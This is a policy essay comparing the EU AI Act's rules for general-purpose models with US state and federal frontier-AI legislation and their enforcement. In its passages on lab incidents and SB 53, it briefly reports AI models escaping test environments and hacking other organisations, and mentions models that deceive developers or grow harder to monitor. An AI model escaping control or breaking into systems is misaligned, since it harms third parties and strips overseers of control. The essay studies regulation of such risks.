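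In other respects the amendment strengthened the AI Office. It now has sole responsibility for most AI products, such as chatbots, whose maker also developed the underlying model. It can inspect these companies' premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. These powers cover the products, and separate articles govern the models.

According to the amending law, the high-risk rules were postponed because technical standards were missing and member states were late in setting up their authorities. Standards give companies detailed instructions, such as how to check training data for errors, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to finish by April 2025, but they fell far behind. Without standards, a maker of recruitment software would have had to guess what "appropriate"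 accuracy meant and might have had nobody to certify its product.

This explanation is convincing for the high-risk rules. The model chapter did not depend on either of the things that were late, because its negotiators had put a single office in charge and arranged for a code that about a dozen experts could draft in less than a year. The code was ten weeks late, a small delay compared with that of the standards. The Commission also had the option of writing temporary specifications for high-risk systems, but these were late too.

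Missing standards do not explain why nobody cut the model chapter in the same law, when companies had asked for that. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause both sets of rules for two years. There are at least three other explanations:

- **Timing.** The developers' duties had already applied for more than three months when the Commission made its proposal. Legislators could have delayed the penalties, but it is more awkward to suspend a duty that companies are already meeting than to move a future date.
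- **Who pays.** The high-risk rules affect thousands of companies in every member state, including machinery and medical device makers with strong links to their governments. The heavier model duties affect a small number of developers, most of them American, and most of the large ones had signed the code.
- **Who decides.** The Commission wrote the proposal, and it is also the body that enforces the model chapter. It had little reason to suggest reducing its own role.

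The rules for general-purpose models have survived, although provisions that put this much at stake for each company are usually weakened. American banks, for example, persuaded Congress to gut section 716 of the Dodd-Frank Act. The biggest AI developers are at least as rich as those banks, but a company lobbying in Brussels needs a government to take up its cause, as France did for Mistral in 2023. By 2025 Mistral had signed the code of practice, and no large member state was defending an American developer.

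Fear of the models may have helped too. In spring 2026, while the institutions were negotiating the amendment, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed governments because it could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the better-known incidents of that summer weeks after the signing, too late to affect the negotiations.

In this case, how late a clause was added therefore predicted little about how it fared. The rules that had gone through an impact assessment and five years of discussion were postponed because they depended on many institutions finishing their work on time, while the late chapter depended on far fewer. This is a single comparison, and enforcement of the chapter began only four months ago.

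### A year without powers

The negotiators also compromised by delaying enforcement. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until a year later. Under Article 111 of the Act, developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The delay mattered in the case of Mythos because the Commission wanted access to the model to assess its danger to European networks, but could only ask for it. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it would make sure of getting access, if necessary, once its powers began in August. Anthropic voluntarily agreed to share the model in June 2026, after months of requests, The Next Web reported.

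Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on a model, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Refusing a request for information or blocking an evaluation can also lead to a fine.

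The AI Office has a small staff and a panel of 60 independent experts to advise it. In 2026 it had more than 140 employees, just over 40 of them in the safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising models alone. At the end of July, the EU announced that it would expand the office.

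### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. They were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents developers from outside the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that this title was misleading because the questions were demanding. He adds that supervision had been very cooperative before August.

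Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about safety, but she did not name the developers. The Commission asked how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. It separately sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

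The safety questions followed a series of accidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later Anthropic said its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, Fortune (2026) reported.

On 11 September Regnier said that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In October the Commission demanded information about the attacks from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the news agency dpa-AFX (2026), in *KI-Angriffe*. In November it asked them for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports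 that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories want the Commission to move from asking questions to running evaluations, and if necessary to fines and removal from the market. They add that the heaviest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, including how much computation they used. The EU has little capacity to check those declarations, which is a weakness in a system that starts by counting computing operations.

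### Models that nobody has released

The Hugging Face attack, one of the summer's accidents, came from models in internal testing. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) asks whether the Act covers such models at all, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree.

The narrow reading relies on three definitions, which a Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), sets out:

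1. A general-purpose AI model does not include a model used for research, development or prototyping before it reaches the market.
2. A provider, the company that carries the duties, is one that places a model on the market.
3. Placing on the market means making the model available in the EU for the first time.

Read together, these provisions suggest that the duties to test, secure and report begin only at release. Under this reading, a company could run a dangerous model in its own laboratory for months without any obligation to the Commission. Another article supports this reading by exempting research, testing and development before release from the whole Act.

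The broad reading also has support in the text. A developer must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will pass the computation threshold, which can happen before training is finished. Under one recital, developers should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life cycle, which begins with the main training run according to the Commission's guidelines. "Loss of control" is on the Commission's list of systemic risks, and a company can lose control of a model before selling it. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face incident under the AI Act, though a careful company might do that without accepting that it had to.

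The wording supports the narrow reading better, because the exclusion is in the articles, while the life cycle is mentioned only in a recital and in guidelines. But a court could give weight to the chapter's purpose, as the Court of Justice did when it extended the GDPR's rules on automated decisions to credit scores. The Commission may also be able to avoid the question for a while, because it can ask OpenAI and Anthropic how they manage the risks of the models they have on the European market.

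The gap probably isn't a drafting mistake, because governments and members of Parliament wanted to protect research, and in 2023 most of them thought the danger began when the public got access to a model. Two days after the deal, Hacker praised the research exemption but warned that its boundaries were ambiguous, giving the example of a university that publishes a model in an open repository. Nobody in those weeks seems to have asked about a model that leaves the laboratory without being released.

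The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the chapter, and by late November 2026 the Commission had publicly done no more than ask questions. If the Commission fines a developer over an unreleased model or orders it to change its testing, the developer can sue, and the EU courts would have to decide when the duties begin.

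## Frontier-model clauses in the United States

Congress has not passed a law on the most capable AI models, so the binding American rules come from the states. These rules cover frontier models, which legislators usually define by the computation used to train them. Most American texts set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's. The 100,000 chips would pass the European threshold in about 35 hours and the American one in about two weeks.

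### The deadlines

California's legislature finishes at the end of August in even years and in mid-September in odd years. A bill must be public in its final form for 72 hours before the last vote. The governor then has about a month to sign or veto the bill but cannot change its wording.

New York's legislature usually finishes its session in June, but its leaders can hold a bill for months before sending it to the governor, who can use that time to bargain. If the two sides agree, the governor signs the original bill, and the legislature passes the agreed changes early the next year as a "chapter amendment".

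Colorado's regular session lasts 120 days and ends in May. The governor has 30 days to decide on bills that pass in the last days.

Congress has no such fixed end to its work each year, so supporters of a disputed AI clause try to attach it to a bill that has to pass, such as the annual defence bill. The banks' allies also used a bill that had to pass to change section 716.

### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

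California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors.

On 15 August, sixteen days before the session ended, an Assembly committee approved a package of amendments:

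- Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophic harm. The earlier text had demanded "reasonable assurance" that the harm would not happen.
- The attorney general could no longer sue a company for negligent safety practices before a disaster, but could still ask a court to stop a dangerous activity.
- The bill no longer created a new state agency for frontier models.
- A false statement to the state about safety would bring civil penalties instead of a perjury charge.

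Anthropic had asked for several of these changes in July. After the amendments, its chief executive wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed the bill and said such rules should come from Congress.

The frontier-model clauses were settled late, after companies and safety groups had argued over the same points for months. The "reasonable care" standard was also less open-ended than it looked, because judges have applied it in negligence cases for more than a century, though never to an AI model.

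Both houses passed the bill in the last days of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, the day before his deadline. His veto message objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security". He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill did not account for whether anyone used a model in a risky setting.

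The August amendments dealt with what the companies disliked and left the size threshold, which had been in the bill from the start, unchanged. The governor cited that threshold as his reason for the veto. It probably wasn't his whole reason, because a year later he signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to study how the state should regulate frontier models. Their final report, published in June 2025, recommended transparency, whistleblower protections and reporting of serious incidents.

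In January 2025, Wiener's next bill, SB 53, covered only whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. He added transparency duties in July, after the experts' report and two months before the session ended. The legislature was already familiar with the subject from SB 1047 and the report.

Legislators made the last changes in early September. They deleted a requirement for outside audits, which would have started in 2030, and limited the fuller duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, the legislature passed it on 13 September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

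SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

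Under these clauses, a company writes most of the detailed rules that it can be punished for breaking, which is an unusual form of delegation. In the first public dispute, in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI answered that the framework required them only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and it called the wording ambiguous. While a vague phrase in a statute can be taken to a judge and then to the legislature, a company can rewrite one in its framework within weeks, as long as it publishes its reasons.

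SB 53 also covers unreleased models, because large developers must assess the risks of using their models internally and send summaries to the state. The AI Act is much less clear on this. However, loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident under SB 53 only if it causes death or injury. A model that breaks out of a test environment and into another company's systems, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, might not meet that condition, although another part of the definition covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls.

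### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after her office had negotiated with the sponsors over a text much closer to California's.

| | Text passed in June 2025 | Text agreed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Those that had spent more than $100 million on training computation | Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
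| Releasing a dangerous model | Illegal if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Supervision | Attorney general and homeland security officials | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

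The ban on release was the strongest clause in the June text and the only one that could have kept a model off the market. Its test, "unreasonable risk", was open-ended, like SB 1047's "reasonable care". The December deal removed both the ban and the test, so no court will have to decide what "unreasonable risk" meant. The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline, which is much shorter than California's, and gained an office with power to write rules.

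Hochul had more influence over the wording than Newsom had over SB 1047's, because she could refuse to sign until the sponsors accepted her changes, while he could only accept or refuse a finished bill. Ordinary legislators had little say. They voted for one law in June, and early in 2026 they had to approve a different one that a few people had settled in private.

The December text was hasty in some ways, but more importantly, outsiders had already examined the wording, because nearly all of it came from a statute that California had spent a year preparing. The agreed text applies from 1 January 2027, so its rules have not bound anyone yet.

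### Colorado's law, which never took effect

The Colorado AI Act of 2024 regulated software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care, whatever the size of the model. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, introduced the bill on 10 April 2024, and the legislature passed it on 8 May, the last day of the session. Much of its text came from a Connecticut bill, which failed that spring after that state's governor threatened a veto.

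Colorado's AI act gave developers and users of "high-risk" systems a duty of care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations" and urged legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC (2026), notes that attempts to amend it failed in the 2025 session.

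In August 2025 Polis called a special session to address a shortfall in the state budget. Legislators also tried to rewrite the AI law, but their agreement on who should be liable collapsed within days. They only postponed the law's start date to 30 June 2026.

Colorado replaced its AI Act at the next deadline. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the new law to the report of a bipartisan legislative committee. Fear of a federal override is a more likely cause than the EU's agreement to postpone parts of its own AI Act, which the law firm lists among the concerns that led to the committee. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and it named Colorado's. The timing of the EU agreement doesn't fit that well, since the EU institutions reached it in May and Polis signed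 the new Colorado law on 14 May.

Elon Musk's company xAI added pressure by challenging the 2024 act in federal court, and Colorado Attorney General Phillip Weiser then said he would not enforce it that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)).

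The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) explains that the new law drops the duty of care and many of the procedural duties, including impact assessments. It keeps documentation and disclosure, and gives people rights when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision about them. That phrase is also open to interpretation, and it raises nearly the same question as the German credit scores did. If a bank employee glances at a score before refusing a loan, a Colorado judge may have to decide whether the score materially influenced the refusal.

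The rewrite came late, and Morrison Foerster (2026), another law firm, calls it "a last-minute overhaul", but Colorado's legislature had by then argued about the same provisions for two years. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that the rewrite had broad support from both parties. The 2024 law was the hasty one, going from introduction to final vote in 28 days. It is the best American example of a fast AI law that legislators had to replace, though it also had powerful opponents who would have attacked a carefully drafted duty of care too.

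### The ten-year ban on state AI rules

Under preemption, a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Developers have wanted it since the states began to pass AI laws, because one federal standard is easier to follow than fifty state ones. In 2025, their allies in Congress tried to preempt state AI laws without setting a federal standard.

On 11 May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee published their part of a large bill on taxes, health care and spending. It included a late insertion, a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The committee voted within three days.

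The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Twelve days later Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, said she hadn't known about the AI section and would have voted no. Had she done so, the bill would have failed. Her statement is among the few pieces of direct evidence that a clause received a decisive vote from a legislator who had not read it, because legislators rarely admit this.

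The Senate considered the bill under a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions with no real effect on the budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore tied the ban to federal broadband money, requiring states to pause their AI rules to qualify for certain funds. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected because her state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices.

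On 29 June Blackburn and Cruz announced a compromise. The pause would last five years. As Blackburn had asked, states could keep laws on child safety and on people's names, images and voices, but only if those laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Critics pointed out that companies could use this phrase to challenge the laws the exemption was meant to save. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day.

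At about four in the morning on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole section. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, and Cruz himself voted against it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because senators had nothing to gain by defending the section in public once the compromise had failed. Trump signed the rest of the bill on 4 July, the date he had set.

The open-ended phrase failed here within about a day, whereas "impair" in the Telecommunications Act lasted ten years in court. One difference is that the people with the most to lose, including state attorneys general and children's advocates, read the phrase before the vote and had one senator who could act on their objection. Another is that few senators needed the AI section. Removing it lost the bill no votes, so nobody had to choose between accepting the phrase and losing the law.

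House leaders tried again in the autumn, this time by adding preemption to the annual defence bill, and gave up in early December. Trump signed his order on state AI laws a few days later. The order set up a group of Justice Department lawyers to sue states and threatened to withhold some federal grants, but it can't preempt anything by itself.

### Preemption with federal rules attached

In 2026 the sponsors of federal bills offered concessions to supporters of the state laws. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft copied most of the state laws' structure, including published frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. The draft also added provisions for licensed private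 auditors, which California had deleted from SB 53.

In exchange, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. They could still regulate how people use and sell the finished product. Many state laws cover both development and the finished product, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out. States could probably still enforce a rule on how companies offer chatbots, but might not be able to enforce one that required a company to retrain its chatbot.

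Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a document from Trahan's office said the draft would displace California's law on training data summaries and "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The document didn't explain how federalizing these laws differs from preempting them. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption "a generational mistake".

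Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which had three sponsors from each party. They had narrowed the preemption clause after criticism. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft but supported the new bill, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

| | Moratorium, 2025 | June draft, 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
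|---|---|---|---|
| State laws it would displace | Nearly all that regulate AI | Those on developing models | Those on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
| Duration | Ten years, then five in the compromise | Three years | No end date |
| Federal duties for developers | None | Frameworks, reports, audits | The same, in three tiers by size |
| Federal power to stop a model | None | None | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk |

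The clause thus became both narrower and permanent. This is worse for the frontier laws than the June draft, because their core duties would never come back into force, but much better for other state laws. California's rule on training data, for example, probably falls outside the new clause because it does not concern catastrophic risk.

### Reading the FRONTIER Act closely

The preemption clause in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) leaves serious doubt about whether SB 53 would survive. Under the clause, no state may "adopt or enforce" a requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas. SB 53 would fall if "new" means anything beyond the federal duties, but would stay if it means only obligations that a state creates after the bill passes. The word "enforce" supports the wider reading because it could cover laws already adopted,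 though it could also refer only to enforcing laws adopted later.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) makes the clause's aim clear and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as its targets. But Senator Durbin also explained clearly what his limit on debit card fees meant, and the judges worked from the statute's text. Since *Loper Bright*, Congress would do better to put such an explanation in the statute.

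The bill also contains a plain drafting mistake. Its definitions are numbered from 1 to 22, but other sections refer to them by letter. The rule for raising the computation threshold cites "subsection (l) of section 2", which does not exist. The letters match the numbers in order, so (l) corresponds to the twelfth definition, "frontier model". Somebody evidently changed the list from letters to numbers without updating the references. A court could easily correct this, as the Supreme Court did with the misplaced quotation marks in the banking act of 1916, and a committee can fix it in minutes.

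The power to change the threshold is a harder problem. The bill requires a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set the threshold at the level that best captures models with catastrophic risk, taking better training methods into account, but allows the official only to raise it. If companies learn to build dangerous models with less computation, the official would need to lower the threshold to follow this instruction but would have no power to do so. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold.

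The bill also has no provision restoring the states' powers if a court strikes down the federal duties, for example because forced disclosure violates the First Amendment. The Communications Decency Act similarly lost most of its limits on speech in court but kept its protection for companies. Adding one sentence to the bill could make preemption depend on the federal duties remaining in force.

The strongest new clause, section 8, works in stages:

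1. The Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary determination that developing, releasing or internally using a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.
2. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict that activity for up to 45 days. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
3. The company may ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order.
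4. A final order needs written findings, lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on fresh findings.
5. The company can challenge the final order in the federal court in Washington.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. The section would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on these grounds. That would protect companies from improvised orders, but it might limit the government's response to an unforeseen emergency.

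The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure about its escaped models changed the mood in Washington. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the escape in *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The bill defines a critical incident to include any loss of control of a model, whether or not it hurts anyone. The sponsors did not write that definition in response to the escape, since the June draft did not require injury either.

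### The Senate talks and the midterm elections

In September, Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Commerce Committee chair) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) tried to agree on a bill before the November elections. On 10 September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected a bill as early as the following week.

The senators published no text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, by Stan (2026), relays what Reuters had learned from aides and others close to the talks. The bill would give developers a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks when designing their products, let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, and let companies challenge such decisions in court. It would also override state AI laws. The senators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests and how much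 power the government should have. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

The federal draft's duty of care and power to block a release closely resemble provisions of SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act that a veto or the last rounds of bargaining had removed in both states. They returned because the summer's accidents had changed what Republicans would support.

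By 16 September the chance to act before the elections was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*. On 29 September the same reporters wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill in time. The deadline produced no deal, and missing it had few consequences for the negotiators, because no existing programme would lapse, the government would not shut down, and they could expect to try again.

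The House bill has also made little progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action by September beyond referral to two committees. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill in the next one.

Many of those members want strict AI rules, according to *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, by Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute. But the president prefers light regulation and could veto a bill. Londono welcomes this division as a chance for a modest law. Because Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override a veto, the president would be in a position like Hochul's in 2025 and could set conditions for signing.

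### Which compromises have met a test

The clauses fall into a few types, and they have had very different amounts of exposure.

| Type of compromise | Clauses | Test so far |
|---|---|---|
| Open standard of conduct | SB 1047's "reasonable care"; Colorado's duty of care; the RAISE Act's "unreasonable risk" | All three gone before they applied to anyone |
| Open limit on state power | "Undue or disproportionate burden"; "specifically regulating the development"; "new substantive obligations" | The first collapsed in a day; the others are only proposals |
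| Number in the statute | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | In force in California since January 2026 |
| Delegation to the company | Published safety frameworks | In force in California; one public dispute over wording |
| Delegation to an official | The RAISE Act's new office; the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary | None; the first starts work under the agreed rules in January 2027 |
| Later start date | Colorado, moved from February to June 2026 and then to January 2027 | The delay gave opponents time to replace the law |

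The open-ended standards of conduct did worst. They would have let courts judge in hindsight whether a company had been careful enough, and companies fought them harder than they fought disclosure requirements. No judge ever applied these standards, so their failure doesn't show that they were badly drafted. More was also at stake in these clauses than in the others, so companies might have defeated precise versions too.

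Disclosure duties have done better, but they have not been tested hard. They require large developers to publish and follow plans that most already had, and a penalty of $1 million is small for companies of this size. The duties have also been in force for only a short time. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.
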